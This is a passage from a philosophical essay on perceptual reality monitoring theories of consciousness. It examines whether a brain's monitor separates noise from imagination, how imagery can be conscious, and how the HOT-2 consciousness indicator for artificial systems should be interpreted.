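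We can count the monitor's discriminations by question, by computation or by mechanism. The question could be the same for noise and imagination, namely whether a signal reflects the world, since neither random firing nor an imagined dot does. But rejecting imagination well takes information that doesn't help reject noise, so the computations differ at least in part. We don't yet know whether the brain uses one mechanism or two.

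### One question

On Michel's account, the monitor determines whether a signal reflects the world as it is right now. The answer is "no" for both an imagined dot and random firing, and the reason doesn't matter for belief.

The difference between imagination and noise does matter for purposes other than reality monitoring. Someone picturing a couch needs the image to plan, whereas random firing has no use. A system that received only "no" from the monitor could not tell which of the two to keep, and the label "internally generated" would not help because it applies to both. Perhaps the system that started the imagining keeps track of it separately, but then the brain has to make at least one other distinction about its own activity besides the monitor's.

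Internally generated activity can also reflect the world. The retina has no light-sensitive cells at the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, yet people looking at patterned wallpaper see no gap. Samuel Gershman points out in *The Generative Adversarial Brain* that early visual areas fill in the missing part from its surroundings. This activity is internally generated, but the wallpaper it represents is there. A monitor that held back all internally generated activity would leave a gap in what people see. If the monitor makes only one discrimination, it should therefore be between signals that reflect the world and signals that don't, with internal origin counting only as evidence that a signal doesn't.

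The question of whether a signal reflects the world covers noise and imagination, but not everything that researchers have called reality monitoring. A speaker's own voice is both self-caused and real, so whether the speaker produced a sound is a different question. The sight of a dot in fog also reflects the world, and how precisely it does so is a third question.

One argument for a monitor of this kind is evolutionary. Animals can see much further in air than in water, so vertebrates that moved onto land had more time to plan before they had to act. Planning with the perceptual system requires some way to tell simulated events from real ones. With more time, animals also have to determine when to stop gathering evidence and settle on an interpretation. Michel suggests that the monitor could help with this too, by ending the evidence gathering once a signal is reliable enough.

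However, this argument applies better to imagination than to noise. Even a fish that has to flee at once has cells that fire at random, so the need to reject noise is presumably older than planning. When animals began to simulate events, evolution could have extended an existing noise filter or added a new mechanism.

### What a discriminator learns to tell apart

The generative adversarial networks from which Michel took the name "discriminator" show how much depends on the monitor's contrast class.

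In such a network, the generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, such as pictures of handwritten digits, and the discriminator estimates the probability, D, that a given sample is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

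V = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

V reaches its maximum of zero when D is 1 for every real sample and 0 for every generated one. If the two kinds of sample overlap, the discriminator has to compromise. A particular sample x contributes p_real(x) × log D(x) + p_other(x) × log(1 − D(x)), where p_real and p_other are the probabilities (or densities) of x among real and generated samples. This sum is largest when p_real(x) / D(x) equals p_other(x) / (1 − D(x)), which gives the best possible discriminator:

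D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_other(x))

The formula contains no definition of reality. It compares how common x is in two collections, and whoever trains the network chooses the collections.

To apply this to perception, suppose x is the strength of a signal. On an arbitrary scale, noise has an average strength of 0, imagery 1.5 and perception 3, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If "other" contains only noise, the probability D that a signal of 2.25 is real is 0.90. If it contains only imagery, D is 0.50, because 2.25 is halfway between the two averages. If it is half noise and half imagery, D is 0.64. All three values are correct, and they differ only because the contrast classes differ.

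The contrast class also limits what a system can learn. In noise-contrastive estimation, a model learns by telling real data from a fixed kind of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that learning slows dramatically once the model has an approximately correct picture of even a few of the variables, presumably because the noise becomes too easy to reject. In an adversarial network, by contrast, the generator produces increasingly realistic fakes. If these cases are a guide, a monitor that only ever had to reject random firing would have had little pressure to become good at rejecting vivid imagery.

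### Gershman's proposal for the brain

Gershman proposed in 2019 that the brain contains something like an adversarial network. One set of pathways runs upwards from the senses and infers what caused the input. Another runs downwards and simulates the input that a given cause would produce. A discriminator receives pairs from both sets of pathways, each consisting of an input and a cause, and learns to tell which pairs began with real input. Gershman places the discriminator in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the hemispheres near the front of the brain, and suggests that people experience whatever it classifies as real.

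Gershman uses this to explain why people facing a papered wall seem to see the pattern in detail even at the edge of vision, where the eye picks up little of it, but don't seem to see the paper behind their heads. They may be just as sure that the paper continues there, so confidence alone would not explain the difference. On his proposal, the simulation of the pattern at the edge of vision is good enough to fool the discriminator, and the simulation of what lies behind is not.

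The contrast here is with simulation, and random firing has no obvious place in it, except perhaps as raw material for the generator, which in an artificial network turns random numbers into organised samples. Although Michel's monitor takes its name from these networks, the analogy supports the discrimination between perception and imagination much more directly than it supports noise rejection.

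It also creates a problem, because if the generator learned perfectly, p_other would equal p_real and D would be 0.5 for every sample. As the brain got better at simulating the world, it would get worse at recognising its simulations. This may never happen in practice, since imagery is usually weaker than perception. A monitor could also use information from outside the sample, such as whether the person was trying to imagine something, but it would then be doing more than the network in the analogy. Gershman calls his discussion "rampantly speculative" and says it is an open problem which biologically plausible learning rules could train such a system.

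### One computation

The three kinds of signal in the example can also show whether one computation could reject both noise and imagery. The table gives the share of each kind that a monitor would accept as real under five rules. The last two rules use a second signal, control, which measures how far the person's intentions drive the activity. Control averages 3 for deliberate imagery and 0 for noise and perception. It has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently of strength.

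| Rule for accepting a signal | Noise accepted | Imagery accepted | Perception accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength above 1.5 | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| Strength above 2.25 | 1% | 23% | 77% |
| Strength above 3 | 0.1% | 7% | 50% |
| Strength minus twice control above −0.75 | 63% | 5% | 95% |
| Strength above 1.5 and control below 1.5 | 6% | 3% | 87% |

If the monitor uses strength alone, a criterion of 1.5 rejects 93% of noise but accepts half of imagery. Raising the criterion to 3 rejects 93% of imagery but also half of perception. A criterion of 2.25, midway between imagery and perception, misclassifies 23% of each. Moving the criterion does not change the sensitivity between imagery and perception, which is only 1.5.

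The monitor could use a threshold of 1.5 when the person is not imagining anything and 2.25 when they are. This would avoid losing real signals unnecessarily, but the monitor would need a second kind of information, namely whether the person is imagining something.

Control provides the second signal. When two signals are independent and have the same standard deviation, their combined sensitivity is the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities. Adding control therefore raises sensitivity between imagery and perception from 1.5 to √(1.5² + 3²), or about 3.35. Sensitivity between noise and perception stays at √(3² + 0²) = 3, because people control neither random firing nor, in this example, what they perceive.

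Giving the control signal too much weight can make noise rejection worse. The best rule for separating imagery from perception subtracts twice the control signal from strength. It accepts only 5% of imagery but 63% of noise, because a weak, uncontrolled signal looks more like perception than like deliberate imagery. Sensitivity between noise and perception falls from 3 to 1.34 because the rule relies heavily on a signal that doesn't help distinguish them. A system could therefore distinguish imagination from reality well and still treat most random firing as real.

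The last rule does well against both by making two checks. One could still call it a single computation, since the formula for D also works when x includes both strength and control and "other" is a mixture of noise and imagery, so the rule could be the same whatever the monitor has to reject. But the monitor would need a model of noise and a model of imagery, and either could be wrong without the other being wrong.

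People seem to use something besides strength. In their 2022 review, Dijkstra and colleagues point to people with extremely vivid imagery who experience it as imagined, and to faint stimuli that people correctly recognise as real. They also describe a 1981 experiment in which people had to remember whether they had come up with a word themselves or the experimenter had presented it. When the task made a word easier to produce, for example by giving its first letter, people were more likely to attribute it to the experimenter. This is consistent with people using control as a cue, although the experiment tested memories and not current experience.

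Control is not enough either. If an intrusive image had the usual strength of imagery but a control signal averaging 0, the last rule would classify 47% of such images as real, whereas people usually recognise intrusive images as internal. A realistic monitor would therefore need further cues. Dijkstra's research plan in CORDIS's *How the brain distinguishes reality from imagination* includes testing how the brain combines sensory signals with control. If strength alone turned out to be enough, as in the simplest model with a reality threshold, noise and imagery would lie on one scale and the case for a single computation would be much better.

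### One mechanism

Researchers have suggested that prefrontal circuits for metacognition let perceptual activity into experience when it reflects reality rather than noise. Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) write that these circuits may also separate reality from imagination, but they leave the question open.

Some of the evidence concerns the paracingulate sulcus, a fold in the medial prefrontal cortex whose length varies between people. Michel cites a study that linked its size to how well people distinguish memories of things they saw from memories of things they imagined. *Paracingulate sulcus morphology is associated with hallucinations in the human brain* reports a study of 153 people that compared patients with schizophrenia who had hallucinated with similar patients who had not. A fold one centimetre shorter was associated with a 19.9% higher likelihood of hallucinations, whichever sense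 they involved. This result would make sense if the area helped to monitor all the senses.

But a hallucination could begin as random firing or as imagination, so this result fits a monitor for either. The monitor might not be faulty. Gershman distinguishes a generator that produces abnormal content from a discriminator that wrongly accepts it, and the length of a fold does not show which has failed.

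Brain scans don't settle the question either. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* combined nine studies of reality monitoring, in which 172 participants remembered whether they had perceived or produced something, with twelve studies of self-monitoring, in which 192 participants usually moved while watching accurate or distorted feedback of the movement. The anterior medial prefrontal cortex was active in the reality-monitoring studies, while a wider set of frontal, temporal and parietal areas was active in the self-monitoring studies. Both groups of studies showed activity in one part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement.

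This is only tentative evidence that the brain separates imagination from reality and self-caused from world-caused events in largely different places. Few of the areas remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the prefrontal result depended on a more lenient threshold. The first group of studies also scanned people while they remembered and the second while they acted, which could produce different activity even if one mechanism made both judgements.

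Stimulating the brain could give better evidence than scanning it. The same article says that stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex improved people's performance, which established the region's causal role. *Modulating medial prefrontal cortex activity using real-time fMRI neurofeedback* says more cautiously that a small stimulation study supports only the possibility of a causal link. It adds that most experiments test memory because researchers find it difficult to test people's judgements about the source of an experience while they are having it.

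Recordings from monkeys avoid that difficulty. Mendoza-Halliday and Martinez-Trujillo (2017), in *Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features*, showed two monkeys a pattern of moving dots. The pattern either stayed on the screen or disappeared after a second, and then the monkeys had to remember its direction. The researchers recorded 272 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is on the side of the brain instead of in the middle. After the first second, 126 of these neurons responded differently to different directions. About a third of the 126 did so only when the dots were visible, 40% only when the monkeys were remembering them, and 28% in both cases.

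A computer program using the combined activity of all the neurons could tell with 91% accuracy whether a direction was perceived or remembered (guessing would give about 50%). Even when it got this wrong, it usually identified the direction better than chance. The codes for perceived and remembered directions are therefore partly shared, but different enough to tell apart. Michel also cites Tanigawa and colleagues, who found that perceived and remembered content looks similar in visual cortex but is associated with different rhythms of activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

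A monitor could use this information, but the program was trained on trials labeled by condition, and nobody has shown that the monkey's brain makes the same classification. The prefrontal neurons' activity could also reflect that visual input continued in one condition and stopped in the other. More importantly here, the experiment had no condition in which random firing could be mistaken for moving dots. It shows that signals in this area can separate perception from memory, but it did not test whether they can separate perception from noise.

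### Which dissociation would settle it

Researchers often cite a double dissociation as evidence for separate mechanisms. Here, one injury would impair people's ability to reject noise but not their ability to tell imagination from reality, and another would do the reverse. Finding only one of these patterns would be weaker evidence, because an injury could affect whichever task was harder.

Research on hallucinations hints that people may accept too much noise as signal yet judge the sources of their experiences normally. *Neurocognitive bases of self-monitoring of inner speech in hallucination prone individuals* cites repeated findings that healthy people prone to hallucinations more often report hearing sounds that nobody played. But *Testing continuum models of psychosis* found that healthy people prone to hearing voices were no worse at source monitoring, and *Intentional inhibition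 but not source memory is related to hallucination-proneness* found no link between hallucination-proneness and source memory in a university sample.

However, *Measurement practices in hallucinations research* notes that the two kinds of task also differ in timing, since people judge the source from memory in one and in real time in the other. It adds that results vary between studies, and that a typical clinical sample of 30 would give a reasonably precise estimate only if the true correlation were around 0.7. A person who falsely reports a voice in noise may also have expected the voice and imagined it, in which case the error was to mistake something imagined, not the noise, for a real voice.

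Even a clean double dissociation might not show that there are two monitors, because a single monitor could produce nearly the same pattern. Suppose a monitor uses the last rule in the table, and an injury cuts off its control signal. It will accept 50% of imagery instead of 3%, while its acceptance of noise will barely change, from 6% to 7%. If a different injury had lowered its strength criterion from 1.5 to 0.5, it would accept 29% of noise instead of 6%, while its acceptance of imagery would rise only from 3% to 6%.

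To rule this out, researchers would have to find the dissociation in sensitivity, which a shifted criterion does not affect, and show that information about strength and control still reached the areas that make the judgement. Ideally, the same people would judge the same faint grating with and without imagining it, so that neither memory nor stimulus difficulty could explain the difference. If damage to one area instead reduced sensitivity in both judgements while leaving the incoming signals intact, a single mechanism would be more likely, although the area could still contain two.

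### A search for a dedicated signal

Higher-order theorists also disagree about what signal the mechanism would use. In the conference abstract *How does your brain know what’s real?*, Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026) contrast three theories. They read PRM as proposing a dedicated signal for reality, and HOSS as treating the vividness of the representation as the main cue. In the third theory, Richard Brown's higher-order representation of a representation theory (HOROR), the higher-order state itself has perceptual content, so it could represent redness as well as that something is real.

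In the earlier example, HOSS on this reading needs little more than the strength scale, whereas PRM adds a separate dimension for the signal's source. This reading of HOSS draws on the later experiments with imagined gratings. Fleming's original version concerned whether there was any content at all, and the contrast with imagination was added later.

Ekhlasi and colleagues looked for the separate dimension in two public sets of brain scans from people who perceived and imagined objects. They used domain adaptation, a machine-learning technique that adjusts for systematic differences between two datasets. *Domain Adaptation-Enhanced Searchlight* (Olza, Soto and Santana, 2024) had studied a similar approach in scans of 18 people, with the aim of helping a program trained mainly on perception predict what people were imagining. A searchlight repeats such an analysis on each small region of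 the brain in turn.

In the new study, Ekhlasi and colleagues searched for two kinds of brain region. In the first, activity represents objects in a similar way during perception and imagination. In the second, activity differs between the two states, and domain adaptation aligns the patterns without making it easier to tell which object the person has in mind. The researchers reason that activity of the second kind may distinguish reality from imagination regardless of content. They found candidate regions in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex.

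These regions are not yet evidence for PRM over its rivals. Perceiving and imagining differ in effort, attention and visual input, and perception is usually more vivid. Any of these differences could change activity regardless of the object. Ekhlasi and colleagues therefore present the regions as a basis for testing whether a signal for source exists independently of vividness and content. Comparing perception with imagination also cannot show whether such a signal responds to random firing. Testing that would require trials in which people reported an object that was neither present nor imagined.

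## Why imagery is conscious if the monitor marks it as unreal

Someone who pictures a red dot has a conscious experience while knowing that no dot is there. This is a problem for any theory on which a state becomes conscious when a monitor marks it as real, since the monitor should keep that mark off imagined dots. Three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. A perceptual state is conscious only if the monitor marks it as reflecting the world now.
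2. The monitor's function is to withhold this mark from imagery, and it usually succeeds.
3. Imagery is usually conscious.

The second claim has to mention success because a monitor can sometimes fail to perform its function. An occasional conscious image could be such a failure, but if every conscious image were one, the monitor would fail almost every time someone pictured anything.

Random firing, unlike imagery, fits the first claim. Neither reflects the world, and the monitor should withhold the mark from both, but people normally experience nothing when a few cells fire at random.

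Lau's own formula is weaker than the first claim. Closer To Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes him as saying that conscious perception occurs "if" a higher-order representation describes a perceptual state as "a reliable reflection of the external world right now". This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it concerns perception, so a defender of PRM could say that the theory was never about imagery. But then something else must make imagery conscious, and since imagining and seeing share much of the same mechanism, it might make perception conscious too, without the monitor.

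### Conscious states that do not feel real

Imagery is not the only conscious state that seems to lack the mark. In their 2022 review, Dijkstra and colleagues distinguish whether an experience feels real from whether the person believes it is real. The two usually agree, but all four combinations occur:

| | Believed to be real | Believed to be unreal |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels real** | Ordinary perception, most dreams | Lucid dreams, hallucinations that the person recognises |
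| **Does not feel real** | Dissociative disorders | Deliberate imagery |

Every cell contains conscious states, so neither the feeling nor the belief separates conscious states from unconscious ones.

In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that they are dreaming, but the dream still feels real. Many hallucinations in Charles Bonnet syndrome also feel real to people who know that they are hallucinating. PRM can accommodate both cases if the monitor automatically marks the activity as real despite what the person knows, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. These cases show that the mark cannot be the person's considered judgement, because otherwise a dream would vanish as soon as the dreamer realised they were dreaming.

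Derealisation, a dissociative condition in which the surroundings seem unreal, is harder to accommodate. Dokic (2023) notes in *The Feelings of Presence, Reality, and Virtuality* that people with this condition can identify objects and act on them, and will duck a thrown ball. One patient, quoted in Teng's *A metacognitive account of phenomenal force*, described "a world I recognise but don't feel". These people are plainly conscious of their surroundings. If the monitor's mark is what makes things feel real, their perceptions are conscious without it.

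A defender of PRM can reply that the mark is still there in some form. Teng allows that even severely affected patients may be able to tell perceiving from imagining, which would mean their feeling of reality has weakened but not disappeared. Deroy (2022), in *The clear and not so clear signatures of perceptual reality in the Bayesian brain*, suggests that the sense of reality may combine several markers, because some confused experiences feel clearly perceptual but still not right. One of these markers simply identifies an experience as perceptual, and a derealised person might keep it and lose the others. However, PRM's defenders count it as a strength that the monitor explains why experience seems to present the world as it is. The monitor explains less of this if the mark can be present while the world seems like a film.

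Dreams may belong in a different cell. Dokic groups them with imagination, as experiences whose objects do not feel present, in the sense of seeming available to act on. Feeling present differs from feeling real. Someone watching live footage of a street, for example, may feel that the street is real but not that it is in front of them. A dream could likewise feel real without feeling present. But if dreams felt neither real nor present, they would be another large class of conscious states without the mark.

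### A separate label for imagined things

The monitor may have more than one label, and any of them may make a state conscious. This view gives up the claim that only the label "real" makes a state conscious. Michel appears to take this view in his definition of consciousness, which only requires the monitor to send the belief system a pointer to a state. The pointer may carry the label "internally generated", so an imagined dot with that label could be conscious. He also writes that conscious states "typically" lead to strong dispositions to believe, which allows exceptions.

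Elsewhere, Michel seems to assume that only the favourable label makes a state conscious. He holds that stabilised images fade because the monitor discards them, and that blindsight patients report seeing nothing because it classes their visual signals as unreliable. If the unfavourable label also made states conscious, stabilised images should come to seem imagined instead of fading, and blindsight patients should feel as if they were imagining the stimulus.

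The passages are consistent if discarding a signal means sending no pointer to it. The monitor then has three possible results: a pointer labelled "real", a pointer labelled "internally generated", and no pointer. Dijkstra and colleagues attribute a similar threefold division to Lau, whose monitor infers whether signals reflect the world, imagination or noise. This would explain why people experience imagery but not random firing. It would also fit Charles Bonnet syndrome, which researchers have mostly linked to spontaneous fluctuations in sensory areas. When random activity reaches consciousness in the syndrome, it looks like a figure in the room, not an imagined one, as expected if the monitor either ignores noise or mistakes it for a signal.

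But the monitor would need a rule for when to send a pointer. An imagined dot gets a pointer too, so the rule cannot require that the signal reflect the world. A bright stabilised image stands out from noise but still disappears, so standing out from noise cannot be enough.

Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that the monitor's output may feed back to sensory areas, strengthening signals that it classifies as real and damping those that it classifies as imagination or noise. Repeated damping could push a stabilised image below the level at which the monitor responds. But it should weaken imagery too, and both are continually renewed, the stabilised image by light and imagery by the person's own effort. Damping alone therefore does not explain why only the stabilised image disappears.

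### A little assertoric force

Imagery may instead receive a weak version of the mark from the monitor, enough to make it conscious but not enough to make anyone believe it.

*The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination* (Rivadulla-Duró, 2025) argues that perceptual imaginings have implicit assertoric force, because associative memory operations treat mental images as percepts. One relevant phenomenon is imagination inflation, in which imagining an event makes people more confident that it happened.

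Whether this helps PRM depends on where the force comes from. If associative memory takes its input straight from the perceptual system, images can influence it without passing through the monitor, so their influence is not evidence of how the monitor marks them. Rivadulla-Duró also discusses two rival explanations that don't require images to have force of their own. One is the Spinozian model of belief, on which people automatically accept whatever they represent and reject it only afterwards. The other is the philosopher Tamar Gendler's proposal that people have "aliefs", automatic responses that can conflict with belief, such as the fear people feel on a glass floor they know is safe.

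Many philosophers would deny that imaginings make people feel assured that their contents are true. Teng calls this feeling phenomenal force, and describes philosophers known as dogmatists, who hold that perceptual experiences justify beliefs because they have it. Some dogmatists think phenomenal force comes in degrees, but even they hold that imagination characteristically has none.

If the mark is graded and the amount of force determines whether a state is conscious, every conscious state must also have more force than every unconscious one. A faint dot that someone deliberately imagines would need more force than a bright stabilised image that has faded from view. This is possible if the monitor treats movement with the eye as much stronger evidence of unreality than deliberate control. But the ranking is odd, because the person is not inclined to believe the imagined dot is real, whereas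 the stabilised image looked like a real object until it faded.

### Images that pass for real

A bolder reply is that imagery is conscious only to the extent that the monitor marks it as real. Gershman suggests that people experience whatever the discriminator classifies as real, which implies this reply if his suggestion covers all experience. The reply keeps the claim that a state must be marked as real to be conscious, but it denies that ordinary imagery is conscious unless the monitor misclassifies it.

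People do sometimes mistake imagery for perception. In a 1941 experiment that Teng describes, Ellson repeatedly paired a weak tone with a light, and many participants later reported hearing the tone when only the light appeared. In a similar study from 1982, with a triangle in place of the tone, one participant called the experience "normal, rather, boring really". Teng argues that these were imaginings because the participants' expectations produced them. When Ellson told people that the tone might be missing, they reported it less often. Psychologists often call such experiences hallucinations, but under either name, participants seem to have taken activity without a matching stimulus as real.

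Most imagery is not mistaken for something real. In Dijkstra and Fleming's experiment, people who correctly reported that no grating was on the screen still described their imagery as somewhat vivid. Someone who holds that imagery must pass for real to be conscious would have to say that these people experienced nothing, or that they mistook their images for real to a small degree. The second answer amounts to the view that imagery carries a little force.

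In a variant of Perky's experiment, Segal asked people to imagine a city skyline while a projector showed them a faint red tomato, and several reported an image of Manhattan at sunset. Teng takes this image to be partly a perception of the tomato that lacked phenomenal force. One could object that people perceived the tomato unconsciously and that this led them to imagine a sunset. Either way, they consciously experienced a sunset without taking it to be in front of them.

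People can also see and imagine at the same time. According to Peters, in *Reality monitoring decision policies and the slowness of consciousness*, a recent proposal by Fleming and Michel implies a monitor that tags only one first-order representation as real. If only tagged states were conscious, nobody could consciously picture a couch while consciously seeing the room it was meant for. One tag for each part of the visual field would not be enough, since people can picture the couch on a patch of floor they see is bare. Peters questions whether the monitor must follow such a policy, but any policy that made only states tagged as real conscious would have trouble explaining how people consciously imagine the couch.

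### Separate processes for consciousness and felt reality

The conflict disappears if one process makes states conscious and another makes them feel real. Teng defends the second claim, arguing that phenomenal force, the feeling that an experience is of something real, is a separate feeling that accompanies perceptual experience, like the feeling that a name is on the tip of one's tongue. A source-monitoring mechanism produces this feeling when it classifies the experience as probably caused by an outside stimulus. Its cues include vivid detail, low mental effort, and fluency (how easily the brain processed the input).

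Fluency is already known to affect another feeling, familiarity. In a memory experiment that Teng cites, people saw a word through a mask of dots. When the mask was light, they read the word faster and were more likely to find it familiar, even if it was new. Teng suggests that something similar happens in derealisation. People with the condition process information more slowly, and visual noise disrupts their perception more than other people's, so the mechanism may wrongly attribute their perceptions to an internal source. How these deficits relate to the feeling of unreality is still uncertain.

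Teng says that this is not a theory of consciousness. A first-order process could make states conscious, and so could a higher-order one, as long as its output was not the classification of those states as real or unreal. Imagery can then be conscious without phenomenal force. The preprint *The Sense of Reality in Consciousness Science* similarly distinguishes how perceptual contents become conscious from what makes an experienced world feel real.

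If the two processes are separate, the feeling might also occur without any sensory experience. Dokic cites Oliver Sacks's reports of people with Parkinson's disease who feel that someone is beside them but never see anyone, though one of them sometimes turns quickly to look. A monitor that only labels perceptual states would seem to have nothing to label in these cases. But the brain might contain an unconscious representation of a person, and Dokic regards such cases as rare exceptions. They also involve the feeling of presence, which Dokic distinguishes from the feeling of reality.

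Dijkstra and colleagues' position is less clear. They describe the monitor as working out the source of a "sensory experience", which suggests that the state is conscious before the monitor judges it. But they also discuss Lau's view that frontal monitoring systems determine conscious experience itself. They consider two ways the feeling of reality could arise. The strength and precision of sensory activity could produce the feeling, while frontal areas produce the belief. Or a frontal system could produce both, the feeling through an automatic route and the belief through a deliberate one.

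Dijkstra and colleagues report initial findings that the anterior prefrontal cortex is involved in lucid dreams but not in ordinary ones, although both feel more real than waking imagination. That area is therefore unlikely to make dreams feel real or make them conscious. An automatic monitor could be elsewhere, and they suggest a part of the anterior cingulate cortex that seems to track confidence without deliberate judgement. Sensory strength alone cannot explain why some people's extremely vivid images still seem imagined.

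PRM is attractive partly because a single mechanism explains both why a state is conscious and why it inclines people to believe what it represents. If the processes are separate, the reality monitor explains only the inclination, and PRM loses this advantage.

### Unexperienced memories and aphantasia

Researchers can use activity in visual areas to decode objects that someone is holding in working memory, yet the person does not seem to see or picture them the whole time. Michel takes this to be sensory activity without the corresponding conscious experience. He adds that for some time after a stimulus has gone, researchers can also decode features of it that people presumably did not store in working memory.

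These traces are a problem for any view on which every top-down state that the monitor labels is conscious. They are not noise, because they have organised content and a memory process sustains them. An accurate monitor should therefore label them as internally generated, and on such a view people should experience them as images.

People may experience the traces. Dijkstra and colleagues list working memory alongside mental imagery as a sensory experience that people attribute to themselves. People can probably remember an object with or without picturing it, and a recording might include moments of picturing. Researchers could test this by interrupting people at random moments, asking whether they were picturing the object, and separately decoding the activity from those when they were not.

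If some traces are not experienced, a defender of the separate label can say that they never reach the monitor, as Michel allows for some signals. These traces last for seconds, but they may be too weak or in a form that the monitor cannot use. The trace of an object that someone remembers without picturing should then differ in strength or format from the trace of the same object when they picture it. If the two traces matched, something else, such as attention, would have to determine which states the monitor labels, and that factor would explain much of what PRM uses the monitor to explain.

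The view that imagery carries a little force needs a similar explanation, because it must give some force to a dot that a person pictures and none to a dot that they merely remember. If images are conscious only when they are mistaken for real, it is easier to explain why stored traces are not experienced, since nobody mistakes them for something real. But the same explanation would exclude ordinary imagery. The view that separate processes determine whether something is experienced and whether it is judged real allows for stored traces that are not experienced, but does not explain why they are not.

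People with aphantasia can see normally but cannot form mental images at will. The vividness questionnaire that Dijkstra and colleagues used in 2024 has an answer that fits them, which is that there is no image and one only knows that one is thinking of the object. Even so, the original conflict remains as long as other people's images are conscious.

The value of aphantasia as evidence depends on what happens in the visual cortex when someone with the condition tries to picture a dot. If nothing happens there, the monitor has nothing to label, and the case can't distinguish between the replies. If the pattern for a dot appears but the person experiences no image, the case is more informative than a memory that isn't experienced, because the person is trying to form an image and inattention is less likely to explain the lack of experience.

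A defender of the separate label would then have to say that the monitor fails to register imagined signals but registers perceived ones. Someone whose monitor failed in this way might still dream vividly, because dreams could receive the label "real". If consciousness and felt reality depend on separate processes, the fault would lie in the process that makes states conscious, and it would be puzzling that it spared perception.

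### Which discrimination makes a state conscious

If any label makes a state conscious, the monitor must label imagery but not random firing, which requires it to tell organised content from noise. This brings PRM close to Fleming's original proposal, in which awareness depends on whether the perceptual system has any content. Telling imagination from perception then affects only how a conscious state seems to the person. But if working memory holds organised content that the person doesn't experience, telling content from noise is not enough to make a state conscious.

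If imagery has a little assertoric force, we get a similar division, with two thresholds on one scale. A state must pass the lower threshold to be conscious and the higher one to seem real. Random firing normally stays below the lower threshold, while imagery falls between the two.

Only the view that the monitor must mark an image as real for it to be conscious treats the boundary between imagination and perception as the boundary of consciousness. This view also fits ordinary imagery worst, and it is compatible with derealisation only if the monitor still marks the patients' perceptions as real.

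If consciousness and felt reality have separate sources, none of the monitor's discriminations makes a state conscious. This view and the view that any label is enough both allow ordinary imagery to be conscious, but they differ on what would happen to someone who lost the monitor completely. If consciousness requires a label, that person would not consciously see or imagine anything. If the processes are separate, the person could still do both, but might be unable to tell whether they were seeing or imagining.

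## Which discrimination the indicator requires of an artificial monitor

Theorists disagree about what the reality monitor does in people, so it is also unclear what a machine must do to have one. HOT-2 requires "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise", but Butlin and colleagues explain this in ways that would lead engineers to build different monitors.

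### The wording of the indicators

Taken literally, HOT-2 requires a monitor to detect only noise. A monitor that rejected random activity would meet this requirement even if it classified every imagined object as real.

Butlin and colleagues give a broader reason for HOT-1. They write that the monitor's function is "to discriminate between different sources of activity in perceptual systems", and their examples include systems that can imagine as well as systems affected by random noise. HOT-1 joins its conditions with "or", so a system that can imagine but has no noise satisfies it. Read literally, HOT-2 would require that system's monitor to reject noise that never occurs.

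The proposed artificial monitor has another task, which is to estimate whether a perceptual representation is veridical, meaning that it represents the world accurately. A first-order network turns sensory data into perceptual representations. A second-order network takes the activity in one layer of the first as input and outputs a single number, the probability that the representation there is veridical. Random activity, hallucinations and distorted reflections should all get low numbers. The monitor therefore has to do more than reject noise, but it doesn't have to identify where a representation came from.

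They summarize PRM as the claim that perceptual states are conscious when the monitor identifies them as reliable, "or in other words, as being sufficiently different from noise". This treats reliability and difference from noise as equivalent, but a vividly imagined dot can differ greatly from noise without being reliable evidence of a dot.

Butlin and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions of the indicators are ambiguous in places. They say that more precise versions would go well beyond what the theories claim and would tend to be supported by less evidence. That is a fair reason to leave the wording open, but anyone assessing a particular machine has to choose an interpretation.

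### Four readings

The noise reading requires the monitor to separate signals from random activity. The source reading requires it to distinguish activity that began outside the system from activity that began inside it. The reliability reading requires it to estimate how accurately each state represents the world, whatever caused that state. The system-relative reading requires it to reject whichever misleading sources the system has, so a robot that imagines needs a more capable monitor than one whose only misleading source is a noisy camera.

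The text of HOT-2 supports the noise reading, and Butlin and colleagues also describe the core of PRM as a mechanism for telling meaningful perceptual activity from noise. But this reading makes HOT-1 hard to understand, because a capacity to imagine would not produce anything for the monitor to detect. One could reply that "noise" covers everything other than the signal, including imagined dots, as engineers sometimes use the word for any unwanted input. This is plausible, but it replaces the noise reading with one of the others.

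The source reading explains why a capacity to imagine matters. However, a representation that the brain generates internally can still be accurate, as when the brain fills in the blind spot. The source reading also fits badly with one of the designs that Butlin and colleagues suggest, in which a system visualises an apple. If the resulting activity is coherent enough, the monitor labels it "real" and the system consciously experiences the apple. On the source reading, the monitor would have made an error, but Butlin and colleagues present the case as a way to produce conscious imagery.

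The reliability reading fits both the word "reliable" and the second-order network's output. It also gives a system information it needs in order to act, since an agent has to know how far to depend on what it perceives. But "veridical" needs a standard of accuracy, which HOT-2 does not set. Suppose a robot's estimates of a ball's distance have a standard deviation of 1 metre in fog. The probability that an estimate is veridical is 38% if it must be within half a metre of the truth, and 95% if it may be off by 2 metres. The reading may also be too easy to satisfy, because many ordinary neural networks already estimate their own accuracy.

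The system-relative reading makes the best sense of the two indicators together. A system that satisfies HOT-1 has something to monitor, and one that also satisfies HOT-2 monitors it. The reading also fits the second-order network, because the probability that a representation is veridical depends on what else could have produced it. But it means that two robots with identical monitors can get different verdicts, if one has an imagination module that its monitor ignores. This result is odd but less troubling than it sounds, since the same monitor can be adequate in one system and inadequate in another, just as a smoke alarm that can't detect carbon monoxide may be enough for one house but not for another with a gas boiler.

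No monitor rejects all misleading activity. The Müller-Lyer illusion misleads people whose monitors presumably work, so the system-relative reading can require only that a monitor reject most activity from the main misleading sources. A more serious problem is that this requirement is easier to meet when a system has fewer such sources.

### Systems without noise

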